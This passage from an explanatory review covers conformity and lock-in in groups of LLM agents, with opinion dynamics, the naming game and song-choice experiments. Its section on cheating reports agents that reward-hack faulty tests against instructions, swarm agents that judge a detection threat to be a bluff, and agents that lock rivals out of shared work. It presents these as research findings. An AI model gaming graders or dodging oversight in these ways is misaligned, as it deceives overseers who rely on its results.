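The capability scores in the table come from the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis (2026) calculates from ten tests of knowledge work, coding, science and other skills. Hashemi and colleagues found that models with higher scores diverged less. The rank correlation between score and divergence was −0.85 in the ranked worlds and −0.55 in the worlds with counts alone, though the second was just short of statistical significance. The correlations between score and relative unpredictability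 were −0.73 and −0.72, respectively.

It is less clear that capability is the reason. The reasoning models have much higher capability scores on average, 32 compared with 11, so the correlation partly reflects the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models. Among the eight non-reasoning models, capability and agreement with intrinsic appeal in the ranked worlds still have a rank correlation of about 0.6, but with so few models this could easily be chance. There are also clear exceptions to the trend. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, has a similar capability score to DeepSeek-V3.1, but its ranked worlds matched intrinsic appeal twice as well. GPT-4o scored 11 and had a closer match than either of them, while the largest Gemma model had a weaker match than the middle-sized one.

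Reasoning models may also have resisted because their agents already agreed more about the songs. Their independent worlds were more unequal, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.53 compared with 0.40. In the two-option theory, the wider the gap in appeal, the larger the jump in popularity a less appealing song needs to lock in. A model whose agents share strong tastes could therefore produce steadier worlds even if it responded to counts as much as any other. The experiment did not measure influence curves, so it cannot separate these explanations.

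Studies of single models under group pressure point to a narrower kind of capability. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) asked 23 models questions they had already answered correctly, and told them that four other models had all given the same wrong answer. The models switched to the wrong answer on 23% of general-knowledge questions, 55% of hard science questions and 71% of questions that required recalling an obscure fact, where they had no way to check the answer. On the general-knowledge and science questions, the more accurate models switched less, but size made no difference.

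Explicit reasoning seems to help for the same reason. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) found in *LLMs Trust Their Own* that asking models to reason step by step halved their conformity to a wrong majority, from 13.3% to 6.7%. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests, reasoning made models more likely to resist wrong answers and to accept right ones, but only on questions they could work out. On other questions, when models resisted more wrong answers, they also accepted fewer right ones.

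When choosing songs, an agent has some basis for its own choice, because its persona has favourite genres and it reads the lyrics. Without such a basis, the link with capability can reverse. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave agents two meaningless options and showed them what everyone else in the group had picked. The more advanced models followed the majority more strongly. De Marzo told Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, that the set-up had "no memory, no stakes, no correct answer". Following the majority is not a mistake there, because the other agents' choices are the only information available and an agent loses nothing by agreeing.

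A model that resists conformity in one task can also conform readily in another. YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, had agents discuss in groups a rule that most of them were instructed to oppose privately. They publicly went along with it, or at least did not object, between 64% and 94% of the time, depending on the model. These rates were unrelated to capability. GPT-4o mini conformed least of the eight models, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 conformed about 90% of the time. In the song experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the most resistant models and GPT-4o mini was among the least. Agents in the discussions were told in their prompts that they wanted to fit in, so models that follow instructions well might conform more, although most conformity remained when YS removed such instructions.

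The evidence therefore suggests only that more capable models tend to resist a misleading majority when they have independent grounds for a different answer. A capability score does not show whether they will have such grounds in a particular task.

It is also uncertain how far the trend extends to the strongest models. The highest-scoring model in the song experiment scored 48 on the Artificial Analysis index. In August 2026, two months before the study appeared, Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on the same version of the index. Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests, so current scores cannot be placed directly on the study's trend line. Newer models may well herd less over songs, as Hashemi and colleagues expect them to on simple tasks. But *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that every frontier model it tested still conformed. Raising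 the number of peers from five to ten often made no significant difference. The effect was strongest when the group's answer was close to the model's own and negligible when it was far away. In a list of 48 reasonable songs, many alternatives are probably close to an agent's first choice.

### Limits of the comparison

Several differences besides the type of participant could explain why people and agents behaved differently. The agents read lyrics, while people listened to music. Agents had to preview exactly four songs, while people could preview anywhere from one to all 48, though they also averaged close to four. People downloaded songs for themselves, and agents recommended them to others. Hashemi and colleagues did not test people on the lyrics and prompts they gave the agents, so they treat the human results as a rough benchmark.

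The researchers left out the music for practical reasons. Few models accept audio, and playing songs to more than 160,000 agents would have been expensive. In an earlier test that they cite, three of five audio models did not do significantly worse when given noise or an unrelated track instead of the right music, so including audio would not have guaranteed that the agents responded to what they heard.

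Position on the page complicates the comparison between people and agents in the ranked worlds. In the independent worlds, most models chose titles almost equally from every part of the list, though Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini modestly preferred the top. People preferred the top much more strongly. Some of the herding among people in ranked worlds may therefore have come from clicking whatever was first. If so, people and agents differ more in their response to popularity itself than the values of *U* suggest. But the counts may have made agents pay more attention to the top of the list than they did in the independent worlds. The researchers propose listing the songs from least to most popular, so that a preference for the top would favor the least popular songs. Position cannot explain the effect in the worlds where titles were randomly ordered.

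All the agents in each population used the same model, so they probably responded to the counts in similar ways, although their personas added some variety. A team that mixes several models might spread its choices more widely, or might follow whichever model acts first.

The counts are a special kind of feedback because they permanently include early choices. Agents outside an experiment often see only recent activity. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) examined agents writing on shared pages, where a feed displayed only the last few edits, and found that they copied what they had recently seen. A page with a few authors was about 2.3 times as likely to attract a new author as a page with none, but having up to 50 authors hardly raised the chance further. In such a system, an early lead may disappear once the edits behind it drop out of the feed, unless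 later agents keep renewing it.

The song task also had no right answer, no reward and no penalty for choosing differently from the others. Hashemi and colleagues suggest that harder tasks, incentives and social pressure could make herding worse even as models improve. Their agents did not talk to each other or explain their choices, so no agent could persuade another that the leading song was poor. Each agent also acted only once, so an early agent could not change its recommendation after seeing its effect.

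## AI agents that see and revise each other's opinions

The agents in the song experiment could not take back a recommendation, but many multi-agent systems let agents replace their earlier choices. In those systems, old choices do not accumulate as they do in an urn. If 50 agents each hold one of two opinions, one agent's switch changes each opinion's share by two percentage points, whether it happens early or late.

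If the agents have no memory of their own, the past affects what happens next only through the current split of opinions. Two groups that stand at 30 to 20 then have the same prospects, even if the majority has been shrinking in one and growing in the other.

### Balanced and tilted starts

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, from "globalism" and "nationalism" to "cats" and "dogs". Most of the runs used 50 agents. At each step, the software picked one agent at random, showed it a list of the other agents and their current opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The answer replaced the agent's old opinion, which the prompt did not mention.

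The researchers describe the state of a group by *m*, the number of agents holding the first opinion minus the number holding the second, divided by the total number of agents. It is 0 for an even split and 1 or −1 for unanimity. In a group of 50, an *m* of −0.6 means that 10 agents hold the first opinion and 40 hold the second.

The main example uses the model Gemma 3 27B, with "gender self-identification" as the first opinion and "biological sex classification" as the second. It covers 25 runs from each of seven starting splits. From an even split, the groups consistently moved to "gender self-identification", so the replicate runs agreed even though the agents were following each other.

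When the starting split leaned far enough the other way, runs from the same split separated into two groups, one ending close to unanimity for one opinion and the other close to unanimity for the opposing opinion. According to the paper's text, this separation begins at *m* = −0.4 (15 agents against 35), but a figure caption gives about −0.6. At −0.8 (5 against 45), nearly every run ended with "biological sex classification".

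Other combinations showed no such split. Groups of Gemma agents always ended with "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels", however few agents started with that opinion. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, always ended with "gender self-identification".

De Marzo and colleagues use the term "collective misalignment" for a group that settles on the opposite side from the one it picks when it starts evenly split. The group is misaligned with its agents' own leaning, whether or not that leaning is correct. This resembles lock-in, but the researchers measured the leaning in agents that could see a divided group, rather than in an independent baseline of agents that saw no other opinions.

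### One curve with two numbers

To explain these results, the researchers measured how often an agent picked the first opinion at each split. For almost all models and opinion pairs, the answers fitted the rule

*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1},

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. This is an influence curve with *m* in place of the share. It is also the same logistic curve that Gelastopoulos and colleagues used for people, with their *b* equal to 2β.

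The number *h* is the agents' bias towards the first opinion. An agent is equally likely to pick either opinion when *m* = −*h*, so an agent with a bias of 0.2 is indifferent when the group leans 60 to 40 towards the second opinion. The number β measures conformity, or how sharply the agent responds to the split. At β = 0, the agent picks each opinion half the time. At β = 1.5 and *h* = 0.05, it picks the first opinion 54% of the time when the group is evenly split, 88% when the group is 40 to 10 in favour and 16% when it is 40 to 10 against.

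The group stops drifting when agents pick the first opinion as often as the group already holds it, which happens when

*m* = tanh[β(*m* + *h*)].

As with the urns, the solutions are the points where the curve on the right-hand side meets the diagonal. At β = 1.5 and *h* = 0.05, they meet at *m* = −0.82, −0.15 and 0.89, which correspond to 9%, 42% and 94% of agents holding the first opinion. The outer two are end states, and the middle one is unstable, so it is a tipping point between them.

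A larger bias shifts the curve to the left, which brings the lower two crossings together until they merge and vanish. At *h* = 0.2, the only remaining crossing is at 97%.

The merger marks the boundary between one end state and two. At that point the curve touches the diagonal without crossing it, so its slope there is 1. The slope at any meeting point is β(1 − *m*²), and setting this to 1 gives *m* = −√(1 − 1/β). Putting that value back into the equation gives the largest bias that still allows a second end state:

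*h*_c = √(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β))/β,

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. If β is 1 or less, there is no second end state at any bias.

| Conformity (β) | Boundary (*h*_c) | Choices for the preferred opinion at an even split, at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |

The last column shows how strong a preference conformity can override. At β = 3, a group can keep an opinion that just over 7% of its agents would choose if the others were evenly divided.

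### Testing the boundary

For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell inside the boundary, compared with about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30% for GPT-5 mini. Smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B had fewer pairs inside, mainly because they conformed less. These percentages describe a list the researchers chose, not the questions agents usually face.

The boundary comes from single decisions, so De Marzo and colleagues tested it on whole runs. For each of the nine models, they picked 20 opinion pairs at random and ran each pair ten times, with about 95% of the agents starting on the side the model disfavoured. Groups inside the boundary tended to stay on the disfavoured side, while those outside it returned to the preferred side.

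This is better evidence of path dependence than the correlations in the song experiment, because the researchers set the starting point. It shows what happens once a 95% majority exists, but not how often chance would create one. In Gemma's main example, none of the 25 balanced starts produced such a majority.

### Leaving an end state

The less favoured end state is stable only on average. Each update is partly random, so a group stuck at 9% can gain several supporters in a row by chance, pass the tipping point and drift to the other end state. A larger group needs more of these chance gains, and the average time before it switches grows exponentially with the number of agents.

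Suppose a round consists of as many updates as there are agents. At β = 1.5 and *h* = 0.05, the fitted rule implies an average wait of about 400 rounds with 50 agents, 7,000 with 100 and two million with 200. Stronger conformity also lengthens the wait. With the same bias but β = 2, 50 agents would need about two million rounds. A 100-round test could not distinguish any of these cases from a permanent majority.

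Group size also affects runs that start from an even split. With the same numbers, about one run in five would end on the less favoured side with 50 agents, but only about one in 100 with 500. Adding agents therefore makes replicate runs from an even split agree more often, and also makes the less favoured ending much harder to leave.

Adding agents that never change their opinion can also move a group out of an end state. De Marzo and colleagues found that enough of these agents could move a group to the opposite opinion. If that opinion was an end state, the group could stay there after the added agents were removed.

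### A thousand agents and two meaningless options

*AI agents can coordinate via majority following beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, *Science Advances*, 2026) reports an earlier experiment that used almost the same procedure with ten older models and two arbitrary letters. Every group started evenly split. In 20 runs with 50 agents, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached unanimity every time, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did, and Llama 3 70B did in some runs. GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always identified the most frequent letter when simply asked to, so miscounting does not explain its failure to reach unanimity.

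These results don't show whether the runs chose the same side, because the researchers reported the absolute value of *m*, which is 1 whichever side wins. They also randomly swapped the two labels between steps to cancel any preference for a letter, which makes *h* effectively zero. This removed any collective bias that could have made the runs agree, so each side should win about half of them. If so, every group could be unanimous even though nobody could predict which side would win.

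*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports that the largest groups able to reach consensus had about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still coordinated at 1,000, the largest size tested. The study's preprint reports the time to consensus among 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents from only one run, so that measurement cannot show how outcomes vary.

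The limits also concern complete unanimity, a demanding standard. The University of Konstanz's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* describes groups above the limit as splitting into two factions, but these can be very unequal, so a group can fall short of unanimity and still have a lasting majority. At β = 2 with no bias, about 98% of agents settle on one side. That leaves one dissenter among 50 agents, who will soon switch by chance, but 21 among 1,000, who will almost never all switch at once. The researchers estimate that reaching unanimity quickly takes a β of about half the natural logarithm of the group size, or 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

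In these older models, conformity weakened as groups grew. But the later study found that in Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, β stayed level or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents and the bias tended to shrink, which would make a second end state more likely. That check covered only three opinion pairs, but it suggests that the earlier size limits do not apply to newer models.

### Agreeing on a name

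Agents can also settle on a convention without seeing the whole group. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 agents play the naming game. At each step, two randomly paired agents each picked a name from a list. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see the choices and scores from its own last five games, but the prompt never mentioned a wider group.

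With a list of ten letters, every group settled on one, usually within 15 rounds. The winning letter varied between runs, but some letters won much more often than others. To trace the cause, the researchers then reduced the list to Q and M and ran each of four models 40 times.

| Model | First choices for M | Runs ending on M | Runs ending on Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 | 0 |
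| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 | 14 |

An agent's first choice, made with no memory, is the independent baseline. These first choices were split almost evenly for every model, yet two of the models ended on M in all 40 runs. Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias, a preference that appears in the group's outcomes but not in the agents' independent choices. The evidence is less clear for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose runs split 26 to 14, because 40 flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 8% of the time. It is weaker still for Llama 3 70B when the choice was between F and J, since F won only 24 of 40 runs.

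The collective bias came from the way agents responded to their history. In Llama 3.1 70B, an agent nearly always kept a name that had matched and switched to its partner's name after a mismatch, so the second choices were still nearly even, with 48.7% for M. The bias appeared in the third choice. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had played Q against M and then M against Q went back to Q only 45% of the time. Overall, 56% of third choices were for M. Agents therefore met M more often in later games, which reinforced it until everyone used it.

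When agents started with empty memories, all 40 runs ended with M for both Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. Ashery and colleagues also started groups in which every agent remembered only successful games with Q. Llama 3.1 70B groups soon switched to M on their own, but Llama 3 70B groups stayed with Q. Counting the winners in the runs from empty memories would not have revealed this difference.

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that the models may have coordinated because descriptions of the naming game were in their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that agents still had to adapt to the names they encountered during the game. Ashery and colleagues also found biased outcomes with reworded prompts and with random six-character strings as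 names. Knowing the game might explain why agents coordinate, but it does not easily explain why they favour one random string over another.

### How group size makes runs agree

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) extended the naming game to much larger groups. With two words and a memory of five games, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories. For four models and 11 pairs of words, the researchers measured the model's probability of choosing each word given each memory. They then used these probabilities to simulate the agents instead of calling the model each time.

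In one example, individual GPT-4o agents had no preference between "White" and "African". "African" won 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and effectively all with 1,000. In a small group, a word that gets a few early matches by luck soon fills everyone's memory. These accidents matter less in a large group, so small asymmetries in how agents respond to their memories have time to determine the outcome.

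In every combination of model and word pair where groups could reach consensus, repeated runs had the same outcome above some group size. That size was only two for one word pair in Llama 3.1 and about 10,000 for another in Qwen's QwQ-32B. An outcome that varies between runs in a test with 24 agents might therefore be the same every time in a larger deployment.

The fixed outcome sometimes differed from the one that individual agents preferred. Llama 3.1 agents initially favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". The outcome could also differ between models with nearly identical individual preferences. Groups converged on "her" with two of the models and on "his" with the other two.

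Flint and colleagues also analysed an infinitely large population, where chance has no effect. For some pairs of words, consensus on the losing word was unstable. For others, the population could settle on either word, and the same one always won only because every agent started with an empty memory. A different start could lead to a different outcome, as in the opinion experiments. Drawing on this work, *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) requires that a norm could have turned out differently in another run, so it does not count a word that large groups always choose as a norm.

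### How much depends on the set-up

De Marzo and colleagues made their agents choose between two fixed opinions, with no option to suggest a compromise or express doubt. *Biases in Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models* (2025) compared multiple-choice answers with freely formed opinions in discussions about funding. Agents mostly reached consensus when they had to pick from a list, but their final opinions were more diverse when they could answer freely. Forced choice may therefore exaggerate how readily groups become unanimous. The two-option experiments also discarded any answer that matched neither option and kept the agent's previous opinion, so a model that often refused to take sides would have helped preserve the initial majority.

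Few agents in practical use see everyone's current position. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) had agents exchange written messages over networks of different shapes. The agents typically reached consensus, and the opinion they settled on depended little on initial conditions. This looks more like a system with one end state than like the Gemma runs with tilted starts. In the naming game, however, agents see only their own partners, and the system can still have two end states.

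Memory could make an early majority last longer or stop one from forming, since the funding study found that agents who knew their past opinions tried to remain consistent with them. The length of the memory also matters. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) leaves unlimited memory out of its naming-game design because it would make early interactions permanently informative. A population with unlimited memory would behave more like an urn model.

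The prompts in the opinion experiments also differed from those in most deployed work. They gave the agent no task, evidence or consequences, and asked it to reply with only an opinion. The researchers switched off or minimised explicit reasoning in several models, although reasoning can reduce conformity when a question gives a model something to work out. An agent that has to defend a decision to a user, or can check a claim with a tool, may give the majority opinion much less weight.

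De Marzo and colleagues tested five versions of their prompt, which introduced the list of opinions as, for example, a survey or a group discussion. The S-shaped curve appeared with all five. But β and *h* changed enough to move some opinion pairs across the boundary, so rewording one introductory sentence could give a population a second end state or remove it.

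## Cheating that spreads through teams of AI agents

An early anchor may break no rule, as when a group settles on "M" instead of "Q", but it can also be misconduct. If one agent cheats and its teammates see the cheating succeed, they have an example to copy and some reason to think copying is allowed.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models, with each design and analysis registered in advance. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct program fails. The instructions forbade any way around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task as specified. An honest agent could fail the test or report it, so any agent that passed had cheated.

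### One accepted cheat

Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, whose agents cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams of 4 or 16, agents could open a file of their teammates' earlier submissions. In the first round, when this file was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone got this sentence, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated. When team agents had an empty file and didn't get the sentence, 4 of 68 (6%) cheated.

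After seeing a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted" in the file, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of agents whose file contained only honest work. Some of this gap could come from differences between problems. If agents are more prone to cheat on some problems, those problems would have more first cheats and more later ones. In other experiments, Vaid planted the cheats to rule this out.

| Accepted cheats in view | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
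|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

These numbers are part of an influence curve, and most of the rise comes at the first step, as it did with the planted ratings on Epinions. When a curve has this shape, a single early accident can sway nearly everyone who sees it. Claude Opus 5.5 was not influenced, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

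Rejecting a cheat did not stop agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file also cheated. Adding a line saying an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

Warnings from honest teammates helped more, but mainly when the cheat had no label. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled and 82% if it was labelled as accepted. The experiment varied the label, not whether the warning came before or after the system accepted the cheat, so it did not directly test Vaid's plausible conclusion that warnings work before acceptance and largely fail afterwards.

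The influence also carried over to a second problem with an empty file, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect ended with the conversation.

### Twelve networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents always submitted honest code, and the other 191 acted freely. Every agent saw what its six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, without labels. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

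Each detailed result comes from fewer than 12 networks. Judging by the agent counts, eight networks worked on one problem and four on another. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later in the four networks where honest agents stayed silent. It reached only 12% in the four where honest agents posted warnings. On the second problem, nobody cheated in any round, although those networks used the same model and had the same kind of cheater planted early.

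The written results give averages for groups of networks but no range across them, so they show little about how far replicate networks diverged. The closest evidence is a comparison of layouts, in which cheating reached 34% in networks with random links and 26% in networks where an agent's neighbours were also each other's neighbours. If all the agents were independent, this gap would be about 2.4 standard errors, which is significant by the usual test. But there were apparently only two silent networks of each kind, and Vaid says the design had little power to detect a difference.

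The single planted cheater in each network also doesn't account for the whole 30%. In the first round after the planted cheat, about 84 of the 764 free agents in the silent networks cheated. The four planted cheaters had only 24 neighbours, so at least 60 agents must have started cheating without seeing a cheat. That is at least 8% of the agents with no cheating neighbour, so the overall figure of 2% must include conditions where far fewer such agents cheated.

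A separate experiment suggests why so many agents started cheating unprompted. In it, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, while none cheated when the file was empty. The honest submissions also gave agents feedback by showing that honest work did not pass.

### One swarm and its history

In September 2026, Google DeepMind published a case study of cheating in a swarm of AI agents. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. Their instructions forbade cheating, but only an automatic grader enforced the rule. The platform copied every accepted proof into a library that all the agents could read.

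The swarm solved 37 problems honestly in about an hour. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader. That agent's accepted submissions went into the library, where other agents learned the method from them, and within half an hour the swarm had claimed solutions to all 34 remaining problems.

Only 14 of the 100 agents cheated, including five that had at first refused. Some of those five reasoned that the threat of detection must be a bluff, since their peers had suffered no consequences. 24 agents objected, for example by auditing the library or warning others, and 62 never noticed. A small minority could decide the outcome because each problem closed permanently after its first accepted submission, so a later honest proof could not replace a false one. The rules of the environment caused this lock-in, much as restrictions on what people could see caused it in van de Rijt's experiment.

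The Next Web follows one run closely. It reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, but not how many there were or whether they followed the same course. One run can prove that such a sequence is possible, and the agents' messages and notes can show how the method passed between them, but a single run cannot show how often this would happen. If each agent had a 5% chance of finding and using the flaw, nearly every 100-agent run would contain at least one that did. If the chance were 0.1%, about one run in ten would. A single observed case is compatible with either rate. One run also cannot show whether the swarm would have stayed honest if a warning had reached every agent before any agent copied the method.

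### The same conflict 120 times

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Claude developer Anthropic, describes repeated runs of a shared task. In each episode, three agents running on the same model had to convert one program into three different programming languages. The agents did not know about each other at first. They soon mistook each other's changes for deliberate obstruction and began to interfere with each other's work.

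Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model and sorted the endings into four kinds: one agent locked the others out, all but one gave up, all three agreed on a truce, or the conflict remained unsettled. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. A single episode would therefore be a good guide to how other runs end for Mythos 5, but not for the two older models.

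An episode's state partway through could also be misleading. In some runs with Mythos models, one agent won by force, then reversed its actions and agreed to a truce.

### The arithmetic of a rare start

In most of these cheating experiments, the researchers planted the first cheat or set a task that honest work could not complete. In ordinary use, a first cheat may be rare. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of starting to cheat, the chance that at least one of *N* agents does so is 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is 18% for 20 agents and 63% for 100.

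*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula but counts decisions instead of agents. If an agent makes 100 decisions and has a 0.01% chance of going wrong at each, it has about a 1% chance of going wrong at least once. Cheating is therefore more likely to start in longer tasks, even if the number of agents stays the same.

They also found that agents that rarely start misconduct often continue it. Four model set-ups took harmful actions in 0–5% of normal tasks, but in 40–95% of tasks where they took over a job already heading towards a harmful action. The researchers used a modified model to write the unsafe first half of these jobs, and they did not observe a chain reaction.

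### When each cheat prompts others

Whether a start matters depends on how many further cheats it leads to. In a simple branching model, each cheat directly prompts a random number of new ones, which follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.5. The first cheat then prompts no others with probability e^(−1.5), or 22%. If it does prompt others, the outbreak dies out only if every chain that they begin dies out too. Writing *q* for the probability that a chain from one cheat dies out,

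*q* = e^(−1.5(1 − *q*)),

which gives *q* ≈ 0.42. So 42% of outbreaks from one agent fizzle, after fewer than three cheats on average, and the other 58% take off.

If each cheat prompts fewer than one other on average, every outbreak dies out. If that average is 0.5, for example, the mean outbreak size is two cheats, including the first. The threshold of one plays the same role as a slope of 1 in the influence curve.

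Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, derive the corresponding number for coding agents that learn from each other's accepted work. Each new agent sees *k* accepted submissions. If θ is the probability that it cheats successfully when exactly one of them is a cheat, and *u* is the probability that it passes when none of them is, the propagation factor is

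*R* = *k*θ/*u*.

Honest successes dilute the cheats among the examples that later agents see. With *k* = 5 and θ = 10%, *R* is about 0.63 on tasks that agents pass 80% of the time, so a small share of cheats shrinks. On tasks that they pass only 30% of the time, *R* is about 1.7 and the share grows. A team that corrects itself on easy tasks could therefore still spread cheating on hard ones.

In the experiments, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats from one agent to the next across the full set of tasks. On hard tasks, cheating persisted in several chains after the agent that first cheated had left. In one set of chains with Gemini 3.1 Pro, cheating increased as the copied code came with increasingly persuasive justifications.

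Models also differed greatly. After seeing ten examples of one kind of cheat, Claude Opus 4.7 copied it in 85% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%. In Vaid's experiments, by contrast, a later Claude model never cheated and the OpenAI models did. GPT-5.5 also cheated more when its first attempt failed and it could try again, doing so in about a quarter of cases after seeing ten examples. As with conformity, a model's resistance in one task is weak evidence that it will resist in another.

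Small changes can limit the spread. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave one agent in a six-agent coding team an idea to promote and instructions to spread it. The other agents adopted the idea much less when that agent could message only one teammate, who then had to pass it on. A brief warning in the other agents' instructions made them almost immune to the idea.

### An average that describes few runs

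Combining the 1% chance of starting with the branching model gives three kinds of run with 100 agents.

| What happens in the run | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Nobody cheats | 37% |
| A few agents cheat, then it stops | 19% |
| Cheating takes off | 44% |

The branching model puts no limit on the size of an outbreak, but a real team runs out of new agents to influence. If each agent can start cheating only once, an outbreak that takes off in a large group eventually reaches about 58% of it. The average cheating rate over all the 100-agent runs is roughly a quarter, but few runs end near that figure. More than half have almost no cheating, and in most of the others a majority of agents cheat.

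Tests on single agents would find a cheating rate of 1%. Trials with teams of 20 would also understate cheating in the larger system, because it spreads widely in only about 11% of those trials.

A simulated town shows the same problem with averages. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports 123, 89, 13, 33 and 2 crimes in five runs under identical rules. The average is 52, but the closest run had 33. However, a single agent instructed to provoke conflict committed most of the crimes.

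### Similar agents and shared triggers

The 63% figure assumes that agents start cheating independently, but copies of one model in the same situation often make the same choice without communicating. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate versions of a project the same name. In another, agents could build anything they found impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Anthropic warns that if one agent makes a bad decision, many others will probably make it too.

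Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* distinguishes between misconduct that spreads from agent to agent and misconduct that many agents pick up from a shared environment. In Vaid's networks, the 60 or more agents that cheated without seeing another agent's cheat seem to have picked it up from their shared environment, which included the faulty test.

A shared trigger concentrates cheating in fewer runs. Suppose that one run in ten contains something that gives every agent a 10% chance of starting to cheat, and that no agent starts in the other nine. The average chance per agent is still 1%, but only 10% of 100-agent runs now contain any cheating, instead of 63%. Those runs have about ten separate starts each. The chance that all ten chains die out is 0.42¹⁰, or about 0.02%, so cheating takes off in practically every run with the trigger.

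If every run contains the trigger, similar agents make replicate runs agree. If only some runs do, the same similarity drives them apart.

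## How much the early steps decided, compared across the cases

Replicate runs can agree closely even when the agents have no shared task. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of a world in which 50 AI agents with long-term memories could contact whomever they liked on three simulated social platforms. All ten runs began from the same starting state. In every run, the agents talked widely at first and then settled into a few lasting pairs. Of 37 measures of the network and the agents' behaviour, 32 were stable across runs. It was harder to predict which agents would pair up, but pairs that formed in at least four of the ten runs were 1.9 times as common as expected from the agents' sociability alone.

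The table compares this world with the main experiments on people and AI agents.

| Case | What later participants see | Do choices accumulate? | Intrinsic appeal | End states | Replicate runs | Did early leads last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, songs in random order | Download counts | Yes | Modest differences | Probably one | 8 | Order of songs mostly recovered |
| People, ranked songs | Counts and rank | Yes | Modest differences | Unclear | 8 | Partly |
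| People, two-option questions | Running totals | Yes | Clear favourite | One | 2 per question | No |
| People, party statements | Which party agrees more | Yes | Small gap between parties | Two on most statements | 8 | Often |
| AI agents, ranked songs | Counts and rank | Yes | Varies by model | Unknown | 8 per model | Mostly, over 720 agents |
| AI agents, opposing opinions | Everyone's current opinion | No, agents revise them | Varies by opinion pair | One or two | 25 per starting split in the main example | Large planted majorities did, on some pairs |
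| AI agents, naming game | Their own last five games | No, old games drop out | Almost equal | One or two | 40 per model | Mainly in small groups |
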